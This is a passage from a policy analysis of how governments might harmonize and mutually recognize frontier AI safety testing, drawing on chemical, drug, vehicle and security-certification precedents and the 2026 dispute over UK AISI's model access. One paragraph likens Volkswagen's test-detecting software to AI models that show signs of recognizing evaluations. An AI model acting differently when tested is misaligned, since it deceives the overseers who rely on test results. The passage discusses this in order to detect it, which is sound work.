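Most of the duties overlap without conflicting. Suppose Heron breaks into another company's network, and Heron's developer finds out at nine o'clock on a Monday morning. If the break-in counts as a reportable incident everywhere, the developer must report it to New York and Illinois by nine on Thursday. It must report to the AI Office by Saturday, because the EU allows five days for serious cybersecurity breaches. California allows 15 days. If the attack had seriously disrupted a power grid, the EU's deadline would be Wednesday. The developer can meet every deadline by reporting to all four on Tuesday, so the overlap just means extra paperwork.

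A company can also use one framework document for several regimes, as OpenAI does with its *Frontier Governance Framework* in the EU and California. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) offers other companies a sample text that draws mainly on the EU Code and, to a lesser extent, on California's law and existing company policies. A company can leave sensitive details out of the version it publishes, but the AI Office gets the unredacted framework.

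The same is true of test results, if the company starts with the most demanding regime. A biology assessment that meets the Code's requirements would give Heron's developer most of what it needs for the American state reports, and the developer could show the same evidence to its auditor under the Accord. A company that started with the state laws might have to redo the work for the EU, because those laws don't require an independent evaluator to test the model.

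UK AISI's voluntary test might fill that gap. The Code defines an independent evaluator as one that is free from the developer's control and does not depend on it financially or operationally, which does not rule out a foreign government body. If UK AISI had the right expertise and enough access to Heron, its report could go into the European file. The AI Office would have to accept the report, and UK AISI would have to let the company pass it on.

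National security causes the first real conflict. Suppose CAISI uses classified information to test Heron and finds that the model helps with a step in making a weapon. The Code requires a full Model Report, but it lets a company redact what national security law forbids it to disclose. Heron's developer can therefore obey both sets of rules, but only by withholding the finding that European officials would most want to see.

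The second conflict concerns political speech. Chinese rules require a public chatbot to avoid content the state considers subversive, while the EU Code lists freedom of expression among the subjects developers must consider when identifying risks. A single version of Heron could hardly satisfy both. The company could train a separate version for China, but testing one version's safeguards would provide little information about the other's. Results from testing the underlying model without refusals could still apply to both versions, but the Chinese filing does not require such a test.

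### When compliance with one law counts under another

All three American state laws have an equivalence clause, which lets a developer satisfy some state duties by following a federal rule. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, California's and New York's clauses cover only incident reporting, while in Illinois the federal rule must also match the state's duties on risk assessment and audits.

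According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the Illinois clause applies only once the state has designated a federal rule as equivalent. A developer can then comply with the state's rule by choosing the federal one and meeting it. If it chooses the federal rule and fails to meet it, it has broken Illinois law, so the state can still punish violations of the federal standard.

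The Accord would be a poor candidate for designation because its signatories promise audits but not to report incidents to the government, the one duty that all three clauses cover. A federal statute such as the FRONTIER Act could qualify if its final text were strict enough. Until then, Heron's developer has to report to each state separately.

These clauses recognize only federal rules, but SB 3444, a separate bill before the Illinois General Assembly, would also recognize EU rules. A developer with a substantially similar safety protocol could satisfy part of the bill by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety requirements for general-purpose models, or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency. That would save Heron's developer a lot of duplicate work. Illinois would also depend on the AI Office to notice and correct failures, because the developer would only have to agree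 to the European rules to qualify.

The EU Code offers much less in return. Signatories may be able to rely on international standards that cover the same subjects, and they need not repeat earlier assessments of a model that are still appropriate. But the Code has no clause that treats compliance with a foreign law as compliance with the Code. Its exemption for models no more dangerous than an earlier one applies only if the earlier model came onto the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 or went through the Code's own process, so a clean audit in Illinois would not be enough.

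### Australia's proposal

Heron's developer may soon face rules in Australia too. On 10 November 2026 the Australian government announced that it would legislate requirements for frontier AI companies that want to operate in the country. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six proposed duties: to have security controls, manage serious risks, undergo independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly, publish a safety framework, and adapt to new standards. A new regulator would enforce them with "significant penalties", and Australia's testing institute would provide the technical expertise.

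The announcement came on the same day as a review's recommendations on how OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government health website. The government had found OpenAI's disclosure inadequate, which helps explain why it wants to hear about incidents quickly. A parliamentary committee had recommended limits on using what companies voluntarily report as evidence against them. The announcement doesn't mention such limits, although the government has agreed to explore them.

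Five of the six duties have close counterparts in the EU Code, so Australia could still write its law to fit existing reports. But the government has not published a draft or said whether the law will cover companies based on computing power, capability or revenue. It also has not said what independent evaluation will involve, so Heron's developer cannot yet tell whether the report from its European evaluator would meet the requirement.

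## How chemicals, medicines, vehicles and security products were harmonized

Pesticide companies can predict more easily than Heron's developer which foreign test results a regulator will accept. If a company tests a new product in Germany by agreed methods, Australia has to accept the data. Governments have similar arrangements for medicines, vehicles and computer security products, but what they accept from one another varies by field.

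| Field | Problem that prompted action | Time taken | What countries accept or share | What each country still decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | Repeated tests and unreliable laboratories | 1971 to 1981; inspection rules in 1989 | Test data | Whether the chemical is safe enough |
| Medicines | Different demands for evidence | 1990 to 1998 for the guideline on foreign trials | Guidelines | Whether to approve the medicine |
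| Vehicles, 1958 agreement | Different rules for the same parts | 1952 to 1958 | Approvals | Which rules to apply |
| Vehicles, 1998 agreement | No American approvals to exchange | First rule in 2004 | The text of rules | Whether to adopt a rule, and how to enforce it |
| Security products | Separate evaluations in Europe and North America | 1993 to 1998 | Certificates, up to a set level | What may protect classified information |

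### Chemicals

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, began its work on chemical safety in 1971 with individual substances such as mercury. According to the OECD's *International Regulatory Co-operation in Competition Law and Chemical Safety*, its members changed their approach a few years later because thousands of new products were entering the market every year and they needed common ways to test chemicals before sale.

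They also needed laboratories they could trust. In the 1970s the FDA, the American food and drug regulator, inspected laboratories and found that some safety studies did not follow acceptable practice. The most notorious laboratory was Industrial Bio-Test, which ran more than a third of the toxicology tests in private American laboratories. Its staff replaced dead rats with live ones without recording it, and made up body weights. A court convicted three men of fraud in 1983. The FDA had already issued rules on good laboratory practice in December 1978, and an international group of experts had written a version for the OECD.

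The OECD's *Decision of the Council concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data* (1981) combines common test methods with good laboratory practice. Suppose a Japanese company wants to sell a new weedkiller in Canada:

1. The company picks its tests from the OECD's Test Guidelines, a collection of more than 160 agreed methods. They cover effects on human health, for example, and how a substance breaks down in the environment.
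2. The laboratory follows good laboratory practice. One named person is responsible for the whole study, a written plan sets out the design, staff who are independent of the study check that it follows the rules, and the laboratory keeps the original records.
3. Japan inspects the laboratory. Every ten years, inspectors from other OECD countries evaluate Japan's inspection programme.
4. Canada accepts the data, interprets them for itself and decides whether to allow the weedkiller.

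The OECD's slogan for this is "tested once, accepted for assessment everywhere". Canada can still ban a product that Japan allows, and it decides which kinds of study to require. According to the OECD's *National GLP Compliance Monitoring Programmes*, it has to accept another country's studies only if that country has passed an evaluation. If Canada has good reason to doubt a particular Japanese laboratory, it can ask Japan for information about that laboratory.

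According to the OECD's *Council Acts on Mutual Acceptance of Data*, countries must by law accept the data, but the OECD only recommends that they use its methods in their own testing. A government can therefore join and keep its own methods, as long as it doesn't make foreign companies repeat tests that already follow OECD methods.

The OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* estimates that its whole programme on chemicals saves governments and industry about €309 million a year after costs. Nearly all of this comes from tests that companies don't have to repeat, and about two-thirds comes from new pesticides. Companies bring out 11 new pesticides a year, spend €21.5 million on testing each one, and sell it in an average of 3.5 regions of the world. From surveys, the OECD estimated that without common rules, each region after the first would reject 35% of the data. The annual saving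 on pesticides is therefore

11 × €21.5 million × 0.35 × 2.5 ≈ €207 million

The 35% is the weakest part of the estimate, because nobody can observe how regulators would behave without the system. If they rejected half as much, the saving on pesticides would fall to about €103 million. The OECD considers 35% conservative, since regulators who had each developed their own methods might well reject more. Either way, the saving is much larger than the programme's annual cost of €8.4 million.

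Doubts about some laboratories remain despite inspections. German authorities withdrew the operating licence of the testing laboratory LPT because they suspected it of breaking animal welfare rules. The media also reported that it had manipulated study results. Authorities were still investigating in February 2020, according to *Animal welfare provisions and good laboratory practice* (2020), a statement from BfR, Germany's risk assessment institute. LPT had supplied 24 studies for the European review of the weedkiller glyphosate. BfR saw no reason to change its overall assessment, partly because the reviewers had more than 900 other studies and publications. With fewer sources, a single false study could have misled every country that relied on it, as a bug in shared software can mislead every laboratory that uses it.

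ENSSER, a European network of scientists, raises the more basic objection that good laboratory practice does not guarantee a study's scientific quality and leaves companies paying the laboratories that test their products. The first point is hard to dispute, because a laboratory can keep perfect records of a badly chosen test.

### Medicines

Europe, Japan and the US used to require different evidence from drug companies. According to EUPATI's course *International Council on Harmonisation (ICH)*, regulators in all three places came to see these differences as an economic burden. Regulators and industry founded the ICH in 1990, and ICH (2021) lists preventing unnecessary duplication of clinical trials among its aims. By June 2026 the ICH had 25 members and 43 observers, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* (2026).

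Experts from regulators and industry draft each guideline. The regulators then consult the public, agree on a final text and put it into effect at home. The ICH does not approve medicines, so two agencies can reach different decisions on the same application, even when it follows the guidelines.

The International Council for Harmonisation's 1998 guideline on foreign drug trials, E5, addresses the problem that people in one region may respond differently to a drug because of their genes, diet or medical care. Chemical regulators mostly avoid this problem because they test on animals rather than on each country's population. According to Pharma Focus Asia, the regulator first checks that the foreign data are complete, then considers how sensitive the drug is to such differences, and finally decides whether the drug needs a bridging study. Hsiao, Tsou and colleagues explain that this is an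 additional study in the new region, which provides enough data on the drug's effects, safety or dosage to extend the foreign results to the local population.

Suppose large European trials show that 100 milligrams of a drug lowers blood pressure safely, but many people in the new region break the drug down more slowly. The company could test several dose sizes in a few hundred local patients. If 50 milligrams produced the same blood level and the same fall in pressure as 100 milligrams did in the European trials, the regulator could approve the lower dose and rely on those trials for most of the other evidence.

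But a small local study can miss a rare harm. Japan approved gefitinib, a lung cancer drug, in 2002, after trials that included Japanese and foreign patients. Doctors later reported a dangerous inflammation of the lungs in about 2% of Japanese patients, compared with 0.3% in a large American programme. About a third of the reported cases were fatal. At a 2% rate, a trial with 100 Japanese patients would produce only about two cases, too few to show that the risk was higher in Japan.

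### Vehicles

In the 1950s, European countries had different rules for parts such as headlamps, so a manufacturer might need a separate approval for each market. A UN working party formed in 1952 led to an agreement in 1958. Under the agreement, a manufacturer takes a sample headlamp to a laboratory that a national authority chooses. If the sample meets the relevant UN Regulation, the authority approves the type, and the manufacturer marks each headlamp with an E and a number for the approving country. Every other country that applies the same Regulation must accept the approval without another test. The approving authority also checks that the factory keeps making the headlamp as approved.

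This arrangement doesn't suit the US, where manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards and the government does not approve a vehicle's safety before sale. The government buys some vehicles once they are on sale, tests them, and can order a recall if they fail. The US therefore issues no safety approvals for other countries to recognize, and has no approval step at which it could accept theirs.

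The US, the EU and Japan negotiated the 1998 agreement to get around this difference. Its members agree by consensus on technical rules, including how to carry out each test, but they don't recognize one another's approvals. A country that votes for a rule must start its own process for adopting it, but may still decide against the rule. The US and China belong to this agreement but not to the 1958 one.

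The 1998 agreement is weakest at getting countries to act. In 2008, its members agreed on a rule to protect pedestrians, but the American regulator did not propose a national version until September 2024.

When countries recognize each other's approvals, a misleading test in one country can also open the markets of the others. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million diesel vehicles had software that could detect an emissions test and reduce pollution during it. European authorities had approved cars with this software, and EU law required each member country to recognize the others' approvals. American researchers had exposed the difference between test and road emissions by measuring exhaust gases on ordinary roads.

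### Security products

By the early 1990s, a company that sold firewalls or operating systems to governments could face separate security evaluations in the US, Canada and Europe. These governments began to merge their rules in 1993, published the Common Criteria in 1996, and in 1998 signed a first agreement to recognize each other's evaluations. About 30 countries now belong to the agreement that replaced it.

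The manufacturer states which threats its product is meant to resist. A licensed laboratory checks these claims at one of seven assurance levels. A higher level means the laboratory examines the product more thoroughly, not that the product has more security features. A government body reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. Members periodically examine one another's certification bodies, much as OECD countries check one another's inspectors.

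At first, members recognized certificates up to level 4. In 2014 they lowered the general limit to level 2, but kept level 4 for products evaluated against a detailed specification that several countries had written together. They had found that general criteria gave laboratories so much freedom that results were hard to compare. Members can refuse a certificate if the product would protect classified information. A smaller group of European countries agreed to recognize higher levels for products such as smart cards.

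A certificate can mean little in practice, as Windows 2000 shows. Microsoft obtained a level 4 certificate for it in October 2002, more than two years after its release and a year after its successor, Windows XP, went on sale. In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread through a flaw in both systems. The evaluation had assumed a well-managed network without hostile users, so the certificate gave little assurance about attacks from the internet.

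### Where the comparison with AI fails

The weedkiller that Canadian farmers spray contains the same active substance that the Japanese laboratory tested. AI models change more easily, and two versions can share a name, as the checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview did. Developers could tell versions apart with a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if the file does. But a better harness can make a model more capable without changing its file. If certifying an AI model took as long as certifying Windows 2000 did, few people would still be using the model by the time it was certified.

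Chemical regulators also agree on many endpoints (the outcomes a test measures), such as eye irritation. They can accept the same measurement while disagreeing about how much irritation to tolerate. AI testers have agreed on endpoints for some narrow tasks, such as finding a hidden string in a computer system, but not for the capabilities that matter most to developers' thresholds, such as "material" uplift to someone making a weapon.

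AI testing also lacks the relation between dose and effect that toxicologists rely on. They give groups of animals increasing doses and look for the highest dose at which they see no harm. Regulators can then set a much lower limit for people. The nearest equivalent of a dose in AI testing is the computing budget, but testers who find no dangerous ability at 50 million tokens cannot assume that none would appear at 500 million. Attackers using a downloaded model also choose their own budget, so regulators cannot limit it the way they can limit how much weedkiller a farmer sprays.

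AI testing also has no counterpart to the OECD's network of inspected laboratories. The companies behind the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI want it to accredit auditors, but an accredited auditor can only check a laboratory against accepted methods, which do not yet exist for many dangerous capabilities.

Unlike a weedkiller, Volkswagen's cars could detect when they were being tested, and some AI models show signs of the same ability. The cars' deception was in one way easier to uncover, because engineers had written it into software that investigators could find. A model may learn to recognize tests during training without anyone intending it, and then there is no such code. A partial remedy, similar to testing cars on the road, is to compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use. This works better for habits such as cheating than for help with weapons,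 which testers would not want to observe in real life.

### What AI testers can still borrow

The OECD's separation of data from decisions carries over best to AI. OpenAI and Anthropic define dangerous biological capability differently, and governments will probably keep disagreeing about how much risk is acceptable. A country could still accept the logs and scores from a foreign test of Astra without accepting OpenAI's verdict that the model is "Critical". To judge the evidence for itself, it would need more detail than a bare score or a pass mark.

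Good laboratory practice transfers to AI almost as well, because it governs how people run and record a study, whatever the study measures. When Singapore and the US got different scores for the same model in 2024, they found the cause in their code and logs. An AI laboratory could adopt a written plan, a named person in charge, independent checks and permanent records before anyone agrees on the right biology test. The Industrial Bio-Test case is a reason to have outsiders inspect those records, especially when the developer pays for the test.

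Bridging studies could let countries avoid repeating entire assessments. The Network found that safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, so Kenya, for instance, could accept a foreign assessment of a model's capabilities and test only its refusals in Kiswahili. The gefitinib case suggests that such a test should not be too small, particularly if the failures it is meant to detect are rare.

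The OECD also keeps its methods current by amending the Test Guidelines almost every year, and in 2018 its governing council let the chemicals committee make these changes itself. Governments could likewise agree once on a duty to accept AI test data and keep the methods in an annex that experts revise. This would not shorten the initial negotiations, which took the OECD ten years, and AI methods would need revising far more often than once a year.

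The 1998 vehicle agreement fits AI better than the other one. The EU, the US and Britain do not approve frontier models before release, so they have no approvals to exchange. They could agree on common test procedures and each enforce them in their own way, although a country can take a long time to act on what it has agreed, as it did with the pedestrian rule.

Following the example of the Common Criteria, countries could start with the evidence that is easiest to compare, accepting one another's automated benchmark results first and adding other tests as the methods improve. But they would probably want the same exemption for national security, which would allow them to withhold or reject many of the most important results on weapons and cyberattacks.

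## Accepting another country's test results

A government that wants to rely on a foreign test of an AI model first has to decide how much of the work to accept. Suppose UK AISI runs Heron, the imaginary American model from the comparison of laws, ten times in a cyber range. People in Canada will use Heron too, and the Canadian government could accept any of four things from Britain:

| What Canada accepts | Example | What Canada still does |
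|---|---|---|
| Raw data | The logs of all ten runs | Scores the runs, judges the risk and decides what to do |
| Test report | "Heron completed the attack in 6 of 10 runs" | Judges the risk and decides what to do |
| Risk judgement | "Heron could take over a typical company's network" | Decides what to do |
| Approval | "Heron may go on sale" | Nothing before release |

Further down the table, Canada saves more work but has to trust Britain more. With the logs, Canadian officials can rescore the runs under their own rules, though they need specialists to do this. With only the report, they have to trust the British testers' scoring. If they accept the risk judgement, they also accept Britain's view of what counts as dangerous, and even OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about that. They can't rely on a British approval because Britain doesn't issue one.

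As of December 2026, no government has publicly agreed to accept another country's test results in place of its own dangerous capability test. Members of the Network compare methods but don't have to use each other's findings. The equivalence clauses in American state laws cover only federal rules. A developer could put a foreign institute's report in its European file, but the AI Office would decide whether it was good enough.

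### Reliance without an agreement

Governments and companies rely on foreign tests informally, usually because they have no other results. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 and kept it from the public, UK AISI was the only government body outside the US that could test it. The institute published its findings six days later, and security experts cited them widely, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. Officials in other countries could use the report but could not check it without access to the model.

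A government could sensibly act on another country's warning that a model is dangerous but refuse to accept its finding that a model is safe, because a mistaken finding of safety can do more harm. If UK AISI wrongly reports that a model is good at hacking, other countries waste some effort on extra defences, but if it wrongly reports that the model is harmless, they may leave their hospitals and power grids exposed.

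Funding also determines which countries rely on others' test results, because few could afford an institute like UK AISI. The Indian Express reports that UK AISI has £360 million in government backing and that CAISI has about $10 million in funding for 2026. The British figure isn't for a single year, so the two aren't directly comparable.

Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, has tried to sell a more formal version. It agreed to develop new tests with the American institute that is now CAISI. Developers would be able to test a model once with Scale and, if they wished, share the results with institutes around the world. But Scale named no foreign institute that had agreed to accept the results, and its examples of test subjects were mathematics, reasoning and coding, not weapons or cyberattacks.

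### Accredited laboratories

A formal scheme would need a way to decide which laboratories to trust. The usual basis is ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard for testing laboratories of all kinds. An accreditation body sends assessors to check the laboratory's staff, equipment, records and impartiality. The laboratory must also show that its methods work and estimate the uncertainty of its results. Accreditation bodies in many countries already evaluate one another, so a Canadian regulator would not have to inspect a British laboratory itself.

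Assessors accredit a laboratory only for particular tests. A laboratory could probably obtain accreditation for running a fixed set of capture-the-flag tasks, because it can repeat them and software can score them. It would have more trouble getting accredited for an expert-led attack on a new browser, because nobody can repeat the attack once the developer has fixed the flaw.

The standard does not exclude laboratories that belong to the company whose product they test, as long as they can show they control the risk of bias, so OpenAI's own testers could apply. Governments would have to decide separately whether to accept a developer's results about its own model.

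### The same model, and for how long

A regulator also needs proof that people are using the model the laboratory tested. A hash identifies a file of weights, but most users reach frontier models through the developer's servers and never see the file. An inspector could compare the hash of the weights on those servers with the one in the test report. An easier check is to give the model the same few hundred prompts during testing and after release, then look for changes in its answers that chance can't explain. This would probably reveal a switch to a different model, but it could miss a little extra training in virology if none of the prompts were about viruses.

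In dangerous capability tests, the tested model often differs from the released one on purpose, because testers want a version without trained-in refusals. The two versions' hashes can't match, so the developer would have to document how it made one from the other, and the laboratory would have to report results for both.

The result should also expire, since people keep finding better ways to draw out a model's abilities. Governments could stop accepting it after six months, say, or as soon as the developer retrains the model or gives it new tools, unless a short repeat test shows little change.

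A finding that a model has a dangerous capability can stay valid longer than a finding that it doesn't, because better prompting may later reveal a capability that the original tests missed. If a model has already broken into a hardened network, later discoveries about prompting won't show that it was incapable of doing so.

### Comparison rounds and the agreement score

Accreditation shows that a laboratory works carefully, but not that it gets the same results as other laboratories. An organizer can check this by having several laboratories measure the same thing and comparing their results. AI testers have one advantage over chemists, because copies of a model's weights are identical, while samples of a chemical may differ. But few developers would send their best model's weights to several laboratories, so the organizer would have to use open models, as the Network mostly did in its joint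 exercises, or have every laboratory test the model on the developer's servers.

The organizer can then calculate an agreement score for each pair of laboratories:

E = (*x*₁ − *x*₂) / √(*U*₁² + *U*₂²)

Here *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the two results, and *U*₁ and *U*₂ are their expanded uncertainties. An expanded uncertainty is usually twice the standard error, which gives a range that should contain the true value about 95% of the time. It should also allow for sources of error besides chance, such as an unreliable grader. An absolute value of E above 1 indicates that the two results disagree.

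Suppose one laboratory reports that a model solves 40% of a set of tasks and another reports 55%, each with an expanded uncertainty of 10 percentage points. Then

E = (40 − 55) / √(10² + 10²) = −15 / 14.1 ≈ −1.06

The minus sign means only that the first laboratory's result was lower. The absolute value, 1.06, is just above 1, so the laboratories disagree, even though their ranges of 30–50% and 45–65% overlap.

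A score this close to 1 justifies comparing logs but not expelling a laboratory. Even if two laboratories used equivalent methods and estimated their uncertainties correctly, their score would exceed 1 by chance in about one of every 20 comparisons. Ten laboratories form 45 pairs, so the organizer should expect about two false alarms per round.

The opposite error is more worrying for expensive tests. Suppose two laboratories each run the same model ten times in a cyber range, and one records three successes and the other six. Their expanded uncertainties are about 29 and 31 percentage points, which gives an absolute score of only 0.71, so the laboratories count as agreeing even though one success rate is double the other. Each would need about 100 runs to reduce its uncertainty to 10 points, which could take up to 10 billion tokens at UK AISI's maximum of 100 million per run. Laboratories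 could also pass by exaggerating their uncertainty, so the organizer would have to limit it.

The score can be applied to results from the Network's 2024 pilot, in which the British and American institutes tested the same model on school mathematics and got 94.8% and 96.4%. If their published margins were standard errors, the absolute value of the score is about 1.02, a borderline disagreement. On reading comprehension it is about 9.4, but the institutes deliberately used different prompts for that test. Laboratories in a comparison round therefore have to follow the same procedure before the score can be used to assess them.

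### The dispute over British access

Arrangements for accepting another country's test results are no use if the testing laboratory can't get access to the model. In September 2026, UK AISI, the best-funded government testing institute, couldn't get access to a model.

In June, the American government had already barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a possible security problem. Anthropic took both offline to comply, though it did not think the problem justified this. KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026) reports that President Macron called the directive "strictly nationalist" but welcomed American officials' recognition of the danger of such models.

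On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without letting UK AISI test it. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. Some American bodies got access. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had not given the model to any organization outside the US. He added that UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

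The reason became clearer on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior official said the government wanted to secure American systems before the companies shared the models with partners, and that it had followed this policy with every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg the next day.

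*UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) describes an order that prompted Anthropic to hold back Mythos 5.1, but Politico described a request and wrote only that Anthropic appeared to have followed it. Anthropic declined to comment. It is also uncertain whether OpenAI withheld anything. UK AISI's early access to Astra doesn't contradict the official's account, since American testers may have gone first.

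British officials publicly played the matter down while lobbying privately. Prime Minister Andy Burnham had just proposed a single set of global principles and standards for AI, and Trump had dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. AI minister Kanishka Narayan later described talks with the Americans and the developers at the UN and at a gathering King Charles hosted in Scotland (The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*).

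On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about it (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026)). Narayan confirmed the next day that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, but the only one he named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). The September request, as Politico reported it, had not covered Google. Narayan did not announce that the institute had received Mythos 5.1.

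### Recognition that depends on access

UK AISI got early access through voluntary agreements with developers, so the White House could interrupt it without breaking a treaty or changing a law. Asked whether the new arrangement would last, Narayan told Bloomberg that a country that relies on foreign technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit).

If other countries had agreed to rely on British reports, the interruption would have left them without one on Mythos 5.1 during the six weeks between its launch and Narayan's speech. De Zoete answered that the institute could still test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps" (Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*). This is a reasonable point when rival models are about equally capable, but it is weaker when one model is ahead of the others,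 which is when officials most need a test.

Even a rule that the US tests first could leave the UK with little time. If the US government used the full month of access it asks for and the UK had to wait, UK AISI would receive the model on the day it went on sale.

The dispute is also a reason for countries to recognize each other's test results. If Britain had been able to accept an American test report on Mythos 5.1, it would have had less need for its own access. But a government that withholds a model until it has secured its own systems will probably also withhold the details of what it found. A recognition agreement could require any government that delays foreign testers to share its own report by a fixed date. Without access to the model, Britain would still have to take the report on trust unless it also received the logs.

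### The call of September 2026

The leaders' call that Finland and Norway launched on 21 September includes some elements of such a scheme. Its signatories included the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The US, China, Britain and France were not on the list, according to Hindustan Times (2026), so the call lacked the support of the two leading AI powers and of Britain, which has the best-funded testing institute.

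The leaders want developers to give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks, according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*. A country without its own institute could get the "trusted evaluation" the leaders call for by using another country's test results, but they did not say whose results to trust or promise to accept any.

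They went further and asked UN members to explore a new institution that would set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when a model crossed a capability threshold. If created, it could run comparison rounds or keep a list of accredited laboratories. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, objected that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. He would rather governments enforced the laws they already have, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions (cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*).

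### The Paris call of November 2026

Governments and AI developers both signed the Paris Call, but published lists of signatories differ. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies. The Dutch government's list has nine governments, including Britain and Japan, and nine companies. The call stayed open to new signatures, which could explain the extra governments but not the missing company. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the meeting, but the US did not sign.

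The common framework that the signatories promised will build on existing ones, according to Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) says the framework will also draw on the Network's work and pay particular attention to cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control. The signatories will also collect the non-sensitive results of evaluations in a public repository.

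The repository is the closest either call comes to recognition. A regulator in Norway could look up a model's results in a standard format without asking the developer or a foreign institute. But no signatory has to rely on those results, and the exception for sensitive results will matter most for tests of weapons and cyberattack capabilities.

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Paris call lacks means of enforcement, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. The French presidency announced no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

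Recognition also saves a developer legally required work only where the law requires testing, and for most of these dangers only EU law does. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that no official EU representative was among the participants in Paris. France, Finland and the Netherlands can't promise on behalf of the EU's AI Office that it will accept a Canadian or Japanese report.

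Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchange between countries on assessing risks but stressed that countries could oversee models differently. This position is compatible with accepting foreign data and test reports.

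## Sharing dangerous findings in confidence

The public repository that governments and companies promised in Paris will hold only non-sensitive results. But a country that wants to check a foreign finding about biological weapons also needs some of the sensitive details, including what the testers asked the model, which tools it had and how they graded its answers. Publishing these details could help attackers, contaminate the training data of later models and reveal trade secrets. Government testers may also rely on classified knowledge that they can't legally share.

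Even a report without technical details carries some risk, because it can alert people to the possibility of using AI to make a weapon. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from March 2025, calls this an "attention hazard". The usual solution is to tell a few people nearly everything and the public much less.

### What companies tell each other

In March 2025 the Forum's six member companies signed an agreement to exchange three kinds of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* defines:

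- Vulnerabilities: flaws in a model or its safeguards, such as a jailbreak that works
- Threats: attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model or manipulate it, including who might be behind them
- Capabilities of concern: abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with CBRN weapons or cyberattacks

Findings from dangerous capability assessments belong in the third category. Companies share information voluntarily, through a system that the Frontier Model Forum designed to protect trade secrets and comply with antitrust law. According to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, companies may use what they receive for only nine purposes, all related to safety and security, such as improving their own tests and safeguards.

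These limits reassure a company that its rivals won't use its disclosures to build better products. They also make it awkward for a company to use rivals' disclosures when applying clauses in its safety framework that depend on what those rivals do. Under one such clause, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a less careful developer releases an equally dangerous model. OpenAI would find it hard to justify using that developer's confidential disclosure for this purpose, because the agreement is meant to make models safer.

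The public evidence that members use the agreement is thin and comes from the Frontier Model Forum itself. In February 2026, the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had successfully shared the information the agreement covers. Its examples are security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, not findings about what a model can do. The Forum also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on prompts that could serve either research or an attack. It did not give the number of exchanges or describe any case in which one company's warning changed another's decision.

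As of May 2026, only the six members took part. The Forum wants to add other frontier developers first and to explore sharing with governments. It warns that companies will hold back if taking part in a confidential exchange can trigger a legal duty to report what they said there.

### What companies tell governments

Governments learn more by testing the models themselves. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models (NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). Developers often supply a version with reduced or no safeguards. Specialists from other agencies can join the tests, and CAISI's agreements with developers allow testing in classified environments. Developers can use the findings to improve their models but don't have to. Anthropic and OpenAI have had such agreements since August 2024, and CAISI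 has renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities (MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*).

The count of 40 is better evidence of use than anything the Forum has published, but it doesn't show how many tests found a dangerous capability or what developers changed as a result. In August 2026, members of Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports. By October it had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Two former officials then told the Associated Press that a White House office had asked the centre's staff for informal reports (América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*). Some critics fear officials could alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while others think closer ties to the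 president could bring the centre more money. A foreign government that receives a summary from Washington now has to trust both the testers and the people who edited the summary.

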